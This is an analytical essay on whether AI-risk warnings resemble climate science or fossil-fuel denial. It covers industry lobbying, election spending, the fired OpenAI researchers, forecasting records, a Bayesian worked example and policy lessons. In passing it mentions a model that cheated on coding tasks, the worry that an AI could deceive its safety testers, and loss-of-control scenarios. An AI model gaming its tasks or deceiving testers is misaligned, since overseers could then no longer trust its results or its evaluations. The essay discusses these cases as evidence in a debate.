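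Some versions of this story overstate what Exxon knew and hid. Supran and colleagues measured accuracy with temperatures up to 2019, and nobody at Exxon in 1982 or 2000 could have known how accurate the projections would turn out to be. The company also didn't keep all its science secret, since 5 of the 12 documents containing projections were peer-reviewed papers. Supran and Oreskes have also given expert help to some of the governments suing oil companies. But none of this explains why Raymond said that reasonable predictions were impossible when his company's scientists had been publishing them since 1985.

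### Baum's conditions

In 2018 Seth Baum asked whether AI companies would behave as fossil fuel companies did. His *October Newsletter* introduced two papers that applied the history of the climate debate to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He starts from the distinction between intellectual and politicized skepticism that Yampolskiy later borrowed. Two people can make the same claim, one to understand the subject and the other to avoid regulation, and one person can have both motives.

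Baum thought a company would be likely to copy the tobacco strategy if it made large profits from AI and governments seriously threatened those profits. He thought the strategy would be effective because there were already many sincere skeptics whose doubts a company could amplify, and because the question was very hard to settle when nobody can study a superintelligent system before one exists. Baum also pointed out that the people who know most about the danger of such systems are the ones who would build them. He compared this to leaving research on smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco.

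Baum found little sign of the strategy in 2018. Skeptics were not paying for advertising campaigns, and with few exceptions they did not attack the people who worried about AI. Of 45 projects to build general AI, only two dismissed the concerns. Baum did notice a few leaders of technology companies playing down the danger, including Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook. But *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), his companion paper, describes "only hints" of corporate disinformation about AI.

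The conditions that were missing or uncertain in 2018 are now largely in place. AI companies have enormous sums at stake, and Anthropic has sold shares to the public, which exposes it to the shareholder pressure that Baum thought could push a company towards politicized skepticism. Regulation is also a serious prospect. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links a jump in lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 to bipartisan criticism of the industry and the possibility of stricter rules. If Baum is right, organized denial should be starting about now.

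### Lobbying, elections and a leaked bill

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending on federal lobbying, to $3.53 million, and OpenAI nearly doubled its own, to $2.22 million. These are *Financial Times* figures, cited by the Norwegian technology site Digi.no in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. By the second quarter, Anthropic was spending more than the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Larger companies spend more, but on many subjects besides AI. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

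Election spending was far larger. AI companies, executives and investors gave political groups more than $180 million before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The centre, which campaigns for limits on money in politics, says the industry is following "Big Oil" and "Big Pharma", but that its closest model is the cryptocurrency industry's recent election spending.

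But AI companies and their backers funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes two networks of super PACs, which are groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on US elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

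The networks spent most heavily on a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on AI, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found from election filings that the networks had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races by late October. Sledge also reports that Anthropic had barred the use of its donations on elections, although its chief executive personally gave Public First $1 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

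A company can accept that its product is dangerous and still fight over who regulates it and how strictly, so this spending is not in itself organized denial. It would count as denial only if it paid for messages that made people doubt evidence of the danger. The filings show how much the networks spent on each race, but not whether the money paid for such messages.

Anthropic's AI bill shows how a company can warn of a danger while resisting stronger rules against it. In October 2026 Politico published the confidential bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already there. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill would have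 overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Because the bill mentions catastrophic risk rather than denying it, the closer precedent is Exxon's 1989 advice to talk more about costs, an argument against acting that didn't require disputing the science.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Their dismissal raises the more troubling possibility that a company might stop its staff from telling outsiders what they know. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI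 had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and that talking to METR was part of the job.

OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further detail. Balesni's side says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared. Even if the researchers' account is right, OpenAI, unlike Exxon, itself disclosed the problem, the Hugging Face attack, and invited METR in. METR published a detailed report in August. The dismissals may still discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, as the three researchers said they feared, and outsiders would then learn less about the next incident.

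### Companies that advertise the danger

The main objection to the fossil fuel comparison is that AI companies warn of the danger themselves. Kayser-Bril calls this a "radically new strategy" and points out that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe.

Kayser-Bril thinks the aim, like the tobacco industry's, is to avoid regulation. In March 2023, while European politicians were working on rules about discrimination and deepfakes, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and praised the industry's voluntary rules. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. AlgorithmWatch adds in a separate position paper that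 stories about long-term risk attract outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

The sequence of events is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the warnings caused the retreat or that executives intended it. Kayser-Bril partly concedes this, writing that executives more likely noticed the power of the story than agreed on it at a secret meeting. The strategy also looks poor by 2026. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people dislike AI systems "that no one asked for", whose makers say the systems may take people's jobs and even kill everyone.

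In 2018, Baum suggested that companies might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their environmental good works. A company gives up little by issuing a warning, so the warning can't show whether the company is sincere. Giving up money for safety would be better evidence. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic says it delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI says it has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Outsiders can't yet judge how much either company has given up.

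Companies can also warn about one harm while casting doubt on another. Kayser-Bril notes that when Meta and YouTube were accused in court in March 2026 of designing addictive products, their experts argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the products, which is nearly the same argument tobacco companies made. Oreskes thinks AI companies could use the same tactic. One of the podcast's hosts told her that OpenAI had responded to departing employees' safety concerns by endorsing a "science-based approach" to AI risk. Oreskes said that such language made her nervous because it can be an excuse to delay regulation, though she would need to know who was using it and what they meant before judging it. She was more certain about the parts of the industry that were fighting regulation, which she called "really scary and really bad".

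If AI companies' public warnings were only a marketing trick, their staff should be calmer in private than the companies are in public, but Mills found that they were more alarmed. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told her that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some said companies should stop training new models. Employees also told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

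Exxon's private view was also more alarming than its public one, so the resemblance is real, but the gap is much narrower at the AI companies. Exxon's chief executive denied that the science could support predictions, while Altman has publicly praised a proposal for limits on AI development, and Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that the technology was moving too fast to keep safe. Mills's sources are also anonymous and described their fears, whereas Exxon's scientists recorded numerical predictions that could later be checked against measured temperatures.

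### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising President Trump on AI, made the opposite charge in November 2025, that wealthy donors had manufactured the alarm. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks blamed these donors, whom he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex," for public distrust of AI. Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a moratorium. By her count, a small circle of donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable money, had spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked.

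Sacks is right that the field depends heavily on a few donors, and readers should know that when a group they fund publishes a frightening estimate. But Weiss-Blatt's total includes money for studying and reducing the risk as well as publicizing it. Roytburg reports that some of Open Philanthropy's money has paid for AI safety research at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which a propaganda campaign against the industry would be unlikely to fund. Open Philanthropy told her that AI has enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that it supports nonpartisan work to manage them.

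Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money", but the poll can't show this because the two countries differ in so many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people were worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the donors had paid to spread. Since then the public has had reasons to worry about losing control of AI that did not come from donors, including the attack on Hugging Face.

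Adelstein also said that when some wealthy people agree that a risk is serious, that "isn't an argument against it". The same reasoning applies to skeptics. An AI investor who doubts the danger may be right, and Sacks's background in venture capital doesn't show that he is wrong.

### What would prove either charge

Baum's companion paper allowed that disinformation about superintelligence could come from concerned citizens as well as from companies, so either charge could be true in principle. The case against the oil industry depends on more than its spending, and a similar case against AI companies would need the same kinds of evidence.

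| Evidence | Oil industry | AI companies | Groups warning about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large spending | Yes | Over $180 million in political donations before the 2026 midterms | Over $1 billion by Weiss-Blatt's count, including research |
| A written plan to change beliefs about the evidence | The 1998 draft and earlier strategies | Kayser-Bril cites none | Sacks cites none |
| Private findings that contradict public claims | Exxon's projections | Anonymous accounts of greater private alarm | Sacks cites none |

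The charge against the companies would become much stronger if someone found a company planning to cast doubt on a danger that its own tests had revealed. The charge against the donors would likewise become much stronger if someone found messages in which a funder pressed researchers for higher estimates, or found that researchers had published high estimates while privately thinking the risk was tiny. Large donations alone don't prove that either happened.

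The lack of such documents from AI companies so far is only mildly reassuring. Exxon's scientists were warning executives by 1977, but journalists did not uncover the memos until 2015. If an AI company were hiding something similar today, the public might well not know.

Oreskes offers a quicker test, which is to look at where people raise their scientific questions. She and Conway grew suspicious because the physicists raised theirs in the *Wall Street Journal* and *Fortune* rather than at conferences or in journals where experts could answer. The test works badly for AI because people on every side of the debate make their case in blog posts, podcasts and social media, so almost everyone would look suspicious.

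### The word "denier"

Calling someone a denier means saying that they reject settled evidence. The word fits people who reject the human cause of warming, which almost no recent climate paper disputes. Whether it fits someone who doubts a danger from AI depends on which claim they doubt.

Richard Stevens, a lawyer, objects to the label in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*. He is replying to *The rise of AI denialism*, an essay by Louis Rosenberg, who runs an AI company. Stevens complains that Rosenberg names no actual denialist and explains the critics' views as the first stage of grief. Denial in that sense is a common reaction to bad news, whereas denialism means rejecting established facts despite overwhelming proof, and Stevens says Rosenberg slides from one to the other. Stevens calls this poisoning the well, which means turning an audience against people before it has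 heard their arguments. (Stevens belongs to an institute known for promoting intelligent design, and dismissing his complaint for that reason would be an example of the same thing.)

Rosenberg has the stronger case on the facts. One of the views he attacks is that AI progress has hit a wall, which the results of 2026 have refuted. But a critic can show that by citing those results. Calling an opponent a denialist adds no proof, and it encourages people to dismiss doubts about other claims, such as the risk of extinction, as denial too, although those claims have no comparable proof. Bregman's charge against the left has the same weakness.

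Baum handles the problem better in his companion paper, where he sorts claims instead of people. Some claims about superintelligence are plainly false. Pinker once wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build general AI, but a survey had found 45 such projects, including one at his own university. Others may turn out to be false, but nobody can yet say which. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that an AI system could become able to deceive its safety testers before they realize it is dangerous. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects testers to catch the problem while the system is still too limited to fool them. At most one of them is right about any given system, and it would be absurd to call either of them a denier before the answer is known.

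The label may also distort what experts say in public. In Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, an artist who works with AI glitches describes policy meetings where people who raise doubts first apologize for sounding like skeptics and insist that they are not. This is one person's experience. If it is common, people who warn about AI have a practical reason to drop the label, because agreement among experts is much weaker evidence if some of them are keeping their doubts to themselves.

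## How much a past alarm says about a new one

People often judge a new warning by how similar warnings turned out. Those earlier warnings are called the reference class. Choosing one is hard because a new warning belongs to many classes, which can lead to different conclusions, and this is known as the reference class problem. A warning about AI, for example, comes from scientists worried about an industry's product, as did the warnings about tobacco and leaded petrol, which were right. But it is also a warning that humanity may soon end, and every prediction that humanity would end by a date now past was wrong.

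### Choosing the class

Climate change can be classed as vindicated science by counting the temperature projections, or as failed prophecy by counting the forecasts of an ice-free Arctic. When people then put AI in the same class as climate change, their conclusion about AI comes from their choice of class rather than from history.

Making the class broader or narrower doesn't solve the problem. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* repeats critics' point that the base rate of human extinction (its frequency so far) is zero, but calls this "only mild comfort". The rate would also be zero the day before an extinction. A narrower class, such as machines more capable than their makers, contains no past cases. A broader one, such as new technologies, contains thousands, but most could never have threatened humanity.

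Past alarms can be hard to label as right or wrong because some were partly right. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor quotes the British politician Stanley Baldwin, who warned in the early 1930s that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attack. Bombers did destroy cities in that war, but European civilisation survived. The war killed about 7 percent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the 17th century.

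The millennium bug is just as hard to interpret. Programmers spent years fixing software that stored dates with a two-digit year, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000, either because the warning worked or because people had exaggerated the danger. Some skeptics say countries that spent little also had few failures, but those countries may have had fewer old computers or used software that someone else had fixed.

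### Remembered cases

Skeptics of AI risk often cite past false alarms. Marc Andreessen, in an essay for his investment firm a16z, argues that every new technology that mattered, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a moral panic. In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, Bailey (2023) cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who said in 1963 that the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving the century, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted that hundreds of millions would die of famine in the 1970s.

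Scott Alexander attacked this kind of argument in a 2024 essay in Astral Codex Ten, after reading a thread which argued that AI would be safe because people had once feared coffee and coffee turned out to be safe. He compared this to arguing that because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must also be a fish. He pointed out that people have also worried too little about tobacco, lead in petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. Anyone who cites past panics therefore has to show that panics are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander doubts that anyone has shown this or that anyone could.

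He then found the same fault in an argument from his own side. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows only that one expert was wrong to call one thing impossible, though Alexander had enjoyed it as a lesson in humility. Experts can also be right when they call something impossible, as they are about perpetual motion.

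Alexander argues that such examples prove so little because of how people find them. History is so full of worries that anyone who looks for a false alarm will find one, whether or not AI is dangerous, so finding one shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the risk from AI. A case drawn at random would be slightly stronger evidence.

The same objection applies to lists of warnings that came true. One online essay listed past doomers who had been right, mostly people who feared that some novelty would destroy a custom they valued. Readers complained that its examples were as selective as the skeptics' and that losing a custom is very different from losing civilisation. A defender replied that the list was meant only to counter the impression that doomers are always wrong. One good counterexample is enough to do that, but the list can't show how often doomers are right.

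Even an honest person remembers a biased sample of past warnings. People remember the warnings about tobacco because it harmed millions and led to decades of lawsuits, but they soon forget a mistaken scare about a food additive. Memory can also be biased toward failed warnings, because people like to quote a confident prophecy that didn't come true by its date and rarely quote a modest forecast that did. To make a fair count, someone would have to choose the sources and years in advance, include every warning in them, and decide what counts as coming true before looking at the outcomes. Neither Andreessen nor Alexander made his list this way.

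### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a feature of a warning can matter compared with the kind of warning it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 percent of alarms turn out to be true. Suppose also that 80 percent of true alarms and 10 percent of false ones come with a tested mechanism, meaning a tested account of how the cause produces the harm.

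Out of 1,000 alarms, 100 are true and 900 are false. Of the true ones, 80 have a tested mechanism, and so do 90 of the false ones. The chance that an alarm with a tested mechanism is true is therefore

80 ÷ (80 + 90) = 47%

That leaves 20 true alarms and 810 false ones without a tested mechanism, so the chance for one of those is

20 ÷ (20 + 810) = 2.4%

The choice of reference class affects the starting estimate. Someone who groups AI with failed prophecies might start at 5 percent, while someone who groups it with scientific warnings that proved right might start at 50 percent.

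| Starting estimate | With a tested mechanism | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 1% |
| 10% | 47% | 2% |
| 20% | 67% | 5% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |

Whether an alarm has a tested mechanism matters more than the starting estimate. Raising the starting estimate from 5 to 50 percent multiplies the odds (the chance that the alarm is true divided by the chance that it is false) by 19, while having a tested mechanism instead of lacking one multiplies them by 36. Two people who disagree about which class of past alarms a new one belongs to would therefore do better to examine its mechanism than to argue about the class.

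This depends on the feature being much more common among true alarms than false ones. If 60 percent of false alarms also had a tested mechanism, finding one for a new alarm would raise the estimate only from 10 to 13 percent.

A missing mechanism counts heavily against a warning only if researchers should have found it by now. Nobody has a tested mechanism that runs from AI capability to loss of control, but even a true alarm about a technology that nobody has built yet would usually lack one. Suppose that at this early stage only 20 percent of true alarms and 5 percent of false ones have a tested mechanism. Its absence then lowers the estimate from 10 percent to about 9 percent, rather than to about 2 percent as in the example. As researchers get more capable systems to study, a continued failure to find a mechanism will count for more.

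### The demand for a date

In March 2023, Archie McKenzie asked by what date the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong if doom had not arrived. The question appears in Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023). McKenzie predicted that Yudkowsky would never admit it, and compared him to Paul Ehrlich, who still believed he had been wrong only about the dates.

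The demand is fair to Ehrlich, who said the famines would come in the 1970s. It is less fair to Yudkowsky, because his main claim is that if anyone builds a superhumanly capable AI with anything like present methods, everyone will probably die, and a year without such a system doesn't test that claim.

But Yudkowsky had bet money on a date in 2017. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms. Bryan Caplan, an economist who thinks the danger is fanciful, paid Yudkowsky $100 at once. If misaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" on that date.

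The bet doesn't show much about what Yudkowsky believed. For someone who can earn 3 percent a year above inflation, it breaks even if the chance of doom by 2030 is about 27 percent. At 5.5 percent, it breaks even with no chance of doom, and Caplan considered it mainly a bet on interest rates. Yudkowsky also never agreed to give up the theory if he lost. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) reports that Greg Colbourn accepted a similar bet in 2026 with the same deadline. Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500 if he loses. With less than four years to go, the break-even chance is about 45 percent. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR* describes an earlier 10,000-euro bet with Colbourn.

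Caplan had to pay first because nobody could collect after the end of the world. Similarly, people can only ever see forecasts of extinction fail, because nobody would be left to see one come true. Rode and Fischbeck made this point about climate catastrophe. An unbroken record of failure is therefore weaker evidence against a new forecast of extinction than it would be against a new forecast of recession.

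Survival is still evidence about a forecast, but its strength depends on the forecast. If the risk were 50 percent a year, humanity would have about one chance in a thousand of lasting ten years, so a decade of survival would practically refute that figure. At 1 percent a year, the chance of lasting the decade would be 90 percent, and survival would hardly count against the forecast. Hubinger's estimate, a chance of more than 10 percent within ten years, could be close to the second case, so if everyone is alive in 2036, that may be the outcome Hubinger thought most likely. Bertrand Russell's odds implied a 25 percent chance of surviving the century, so survival favors a forecast of certain survival over his, but only by about four to one.

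A milestone is a fairer test of a conditional warning than a date is. In the prediction market *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, traders bet on whether Yudkowsky will admit error if AI systems come to earn a larger share of world output than human workers do and some people are still alive up to two years later. They put the chance of an admission at 46 percent. But the result would come too late to help anyone decide what to do now.

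Some people who worry about AI have accepted a deadline for judging their warnings. One wrote in early 2025 that if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appeared within ten years, it would be fair to say the safety movement had cried wolf. Skeptics could make the same kind of commitment. McKenzie wrote that history would prove Yudkowsky wrong, but gave no date or event that would show Yudkowsky was right.

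### When a warning can't fail

The Dossier accuses alarmists of treating any jobs figures as confirmation. Anyone who did that would be making a mistake in arithmetic. In the worked example, 17 percent of alarms have a tested mechanism and 83 percent don't. The average of the two revised estimates, weighted by those shares, is the original 10 percent:

(0.17 × 47%) + (0.83 × 2.4%) = 10%

If finding something would raise an estimate, failing to find it must lower the estimate at least a little. Someone who says layoffs would make them more worried must therefore become less worried when the layoffs don't come.

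The Dossier quotes nobody who breaks this rule, though its own argument comes close to breaking it. It concedes that entry-level hiring has weakened in some fields, but says the most likely reason is that managers believed the alarm about AI. If steady hiring shows that the alarm was false, and weak hiring shows only that the alarm did damage, then no hiring figures can count against The Dossier. Its explanation might be correct, but it needs separate evidence, such as a comparison of hiring at similar firms whose managers hold different views of AI.

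Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a better version of the charge. They work at Mechanize, an AI company, and are responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They ask what the theory predicts about existing AI systems, rather than asking for proof from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. They argue that if the theory predicts nothing about existing systems, it is unfalsifiable in practice.

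Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from existing systems, including a model that cheated on coding tasks and a chatbot that praised Hitler. They say their theory of "alien drives" predicts such behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviour is all too human and so supports the opposite theory. But if these cases can count against the theory, it is not completely unfalsifiable. Their more damaging complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee that language models would be this easy to make friendly, and decided afterwards that their theory had allowed for it all along. The remedy is for both sides to write down their predictions for the next generation of systems before anyone tests them.

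A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay objected to their insistence that only empirical evidence counts. Theory can justify a warning before the harm appears, as it did for the Charney panel, but a theory is more convincing when researchers have already measured parts of it.

Landau-Taylor thinks careful authors escape refutation in a different way. They describe a catastrophe as a possible scenario, activists and journalists drop the caveats, and when nothing happens the authors can truthfully say they never predicted it. He still thinks each warning should be judged on its technical merits. He advises asking for an argument that covers every step, especially the one from "possible" to "soon". This is a better test than asking for a date, because a reader can apply it straight away.

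### Who has cried wolf

People who worry about AI have made several kinds of prediction, with very different results. Marcus's *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* approvingly quotes Casey Mock's claim that the forecasts of the "doomer community" have been "nearly without exception, wrong". That claim is too sweeping.

The clearest failures are old forecasts by Yudkowsky, which Garfinkel collects in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet to arrive "no later than 2010". In 2001 he thought his own small team would probably build an AI that surpassed humans around 2008 or 2010. He called the second forecast "only a guess" and gave a range that ran to 2020, but both forecasts were wrong. He was about 20 when he made the first and has since disowned his early work. Garfinkel admits to picking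 bad examples on purpose and says a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. These failures are a good reason not to adopt Yudkowsky's confidence about timing, but they are little evidence about misalignment, since the first forecast concerned a different technology and the second was too optimistic about his own project.

A later mistake bears more directly on the case for AI risk. In a 2008 debate, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement, with little computing power, writing an AI that could reprogram itself and then improve explosively. He thought world output might plausibly grow by a factor of 10 to the power of 20 in little more than a week. Progress has instead taken years and required enormous amounts of data and computing power. Garfinkel notes that early arguments for AI risk relied heavily on a sudden takeoff like this, so the error directly weakens those arguments.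 Warnings that assume gradual progress do not depend on a sudden takeoff.

Critics also cite GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI held back in 2019 because it worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. This is a fair example of excessive caution about one model, but it is not a failed prediction of extinction, because OpenAI's worry was not that GPT-2 would escape control. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic delayed the general release of Mythos because of its hacking ability and gave selected companies time to prepare defences. The break-ins during safety tests later that year showed that such abilities were a real concern. Dismissing the Mythos warning because of GPT-2 would have meant relying on how similar the two announcements were and ignoring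 how the models differed.

Some proposed rules have also made the movement look alarmist. In 2023 the nonprofit The Future Society proposed strict requirements for models that it thought could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. The threshold was so low that Meta had already openly released a model above it. When harmless models keep crossing a threshold, people have a reason to distrust the next proposed threshold, even though proposing a precaution is not the same as predicting disaster without it.

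Forecasts of AI progress have done much better. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, described what he expected each year through 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far (2025)* judged 19 of his 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 totally correct. The share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. Collier (2026) called the predictions "frighteningly accurate" in an interview about the forecast, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo is famous partly because he did well, and forecasters from 2021 who did badly have been forgotten, so this is not a fair sample either. But it is enough to show that Mock's claim is wrong.

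According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the growth in AI-written propaganda that Kokotajlo expected had not appeared. He predicted AI's capabilities better than the harm people would do with them, though this is only one forecaster and one harm.

*AI 2027* will soon face a test. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025 and to earlier ones in 2026, according to FutureSearch. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, critics will quote the title. It named the year the authors thought most likely, but their medians for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2032. They will deserve criticism for the title in 2028, but for the forecast itself only if those later years also pass without AGI.

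## Which lessons for action carry over from climate

People use climate change as a guide to handling AI, as well as evidence that AI is dangerous. Someone who thinks the climate record is no evidence about the odds of an AI catastrophe can still learn from it how treaties fail, or how a scientific warning becomes a partisan dispute. How well those lessons apply to AI depends on whether the two problems have a similar structure, for example in how quickly the harm arrives and who has to act to prevent it.

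A lesson from climate can fail to carry over to AI because it is false about climate, or because it was true there for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Even a lesson that does carry over isn't evidence that AI is dangerous. It only helps people decide how to act if they already think the danger is worth some effort to reduce.

### How the two problems differ

| Feature | Climate change | Loss of control of AI |
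|---|---|---|
| Speed | Decades | Possibly years |
| Who has to act | Billions of emitters | A few leading companies and perhaps two dozen states, for now |
| Onset | Mostly gradual, with some tipping points | Possibly sudden |
| Reversibility | Partial | Possibly none |
| Cost of restraint | Trillions of dollars in new equipment, with clean substitutes available | Little equipment, but the benefits of more capable AI come later or never |

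The difference in speed between climate change and AI has the clearest consequences for policy. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) says that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change and that "for AI, decades could be too long". It argues that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early, and therefore proposes rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows.

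Progress since then supports their worry about timing. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a hundredfold in two years, which gives a legislature little time to act. Rapid progress doesn't prove that harm will follow, but automatic rules let people who disagree about the pace of AI agree on a law now, because the strict parts would never apply if progress stalled. The weak point of these rules is measurement. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues acknowledge that tests can reveal a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out, so they want large safety margins. METR already has trouble putting an upper limit on what the newest models can do.

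*Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), an essay by a longtime climate campaigner, suggests that AI may be the easier problem because so few companies are involved. It adds that AI's benefits make restraint harder to argue for, since people claim that AI could cure cancer and nobody claimed that of fossil fuels. This understates the benefits of fossil fuels, which have heated homes and powered factories for two centuries. The more important difference is that clean energy can replace fossil fuels. A lamp works equally well on solar or coal power, but nobody has a safe substitute that does everything a more capable AI system would do.

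In *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023), Steve Newman doubts that safe AI will ever beat unsafe AI on price and performance, the way clean energy has begun to beat fossil fuels. He suggests that limits on the spread of nuclear weapons may be a better model in that respect. He also calls the dollar cost of AI safety trivial compared with the cost of rebuilding the energy system. But he excludes, in a footnote, the opportunities lost by not rushing ahead, and for anyone who expects AI to cure diseases, those matter more than the money.

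Some differences could make AI risk easier to act on. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith notes that harm from AI may be more immediate and direct than harm from warming, and easier to trace to its cause. He still finds the comparison sobering, because companies and governments might press ahead even if everyone knew their safety methods were inadequate. Some would think the risk was low, and others would accept it for profit or advantage.

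The economist Martin Weitzman argued that a small chance of ruin can justify strong climate policy even when nobody can calculate that chance precisely. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies this argument to AI, which it calls "climate change on steroids" because the worst outcomes could come within years. Weitzman's reasoning does apply to AI, but it also applies to every other conceivable disaster, so a government can't use it to decide which ones to spend money on, or how much.

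### Winning over the people who stand to lose

Baum and three co-authors (2022) compared AI with biotechnology, nuclear weapons and asteroids as well as global warming, so their advice depends less on one hand-picked precedent. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, a summary from Baum's research institute, GCRI, first warns that people may not act on a risk even when it is extremely severe. Incentives and culture also influence how people see a risk, especially when its size is uncertain, and broader political conditions affect both the risk and the response. The most practical lesson is that efforts to reduce a risk often need support from people who would lose out because of them.

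The oil companies' campaign to spread doubt about climate change fits this well. The prospects for action on AI may be better, since many people in the industry admit the danger. But Anthropic's leaked bill shows that they may still resist strict rules.

The energy industry has found one way to win such support. According to Resources, a large solar project in Indiana overcame early opposition and now provides millions of dollars in property taxes and land payments. The article recommends the same approach to builders of AI data centres, where local opposition has stopped or delayed about $156 billion of investment. But Newman points out that red tape now mostly blocks clean energy projects, which slows the fight against climate change, while red tape that slows AI gives safety researchers more time. The article's advice is therefore sound for anyone who wants data centres built, but someone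 who wants AI to slow down may prefer that local opposition continue.

### Step-by-step progress

The main lesson Newman draws from climate campaigning is patience. In 1975, solar panels cost about 400 times as much as in 2023, and few of today's climate solutions were practical. Campaigners spent decades building organisations and relationships with politicians, so when Congress was ready to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on clean energy in 2022, they had well-designed policies to offer. Newman wants people who worry about AI to do the same and to start with small victories, such as a rule requiring AI companies to watermark generated content once a reliable method exists.

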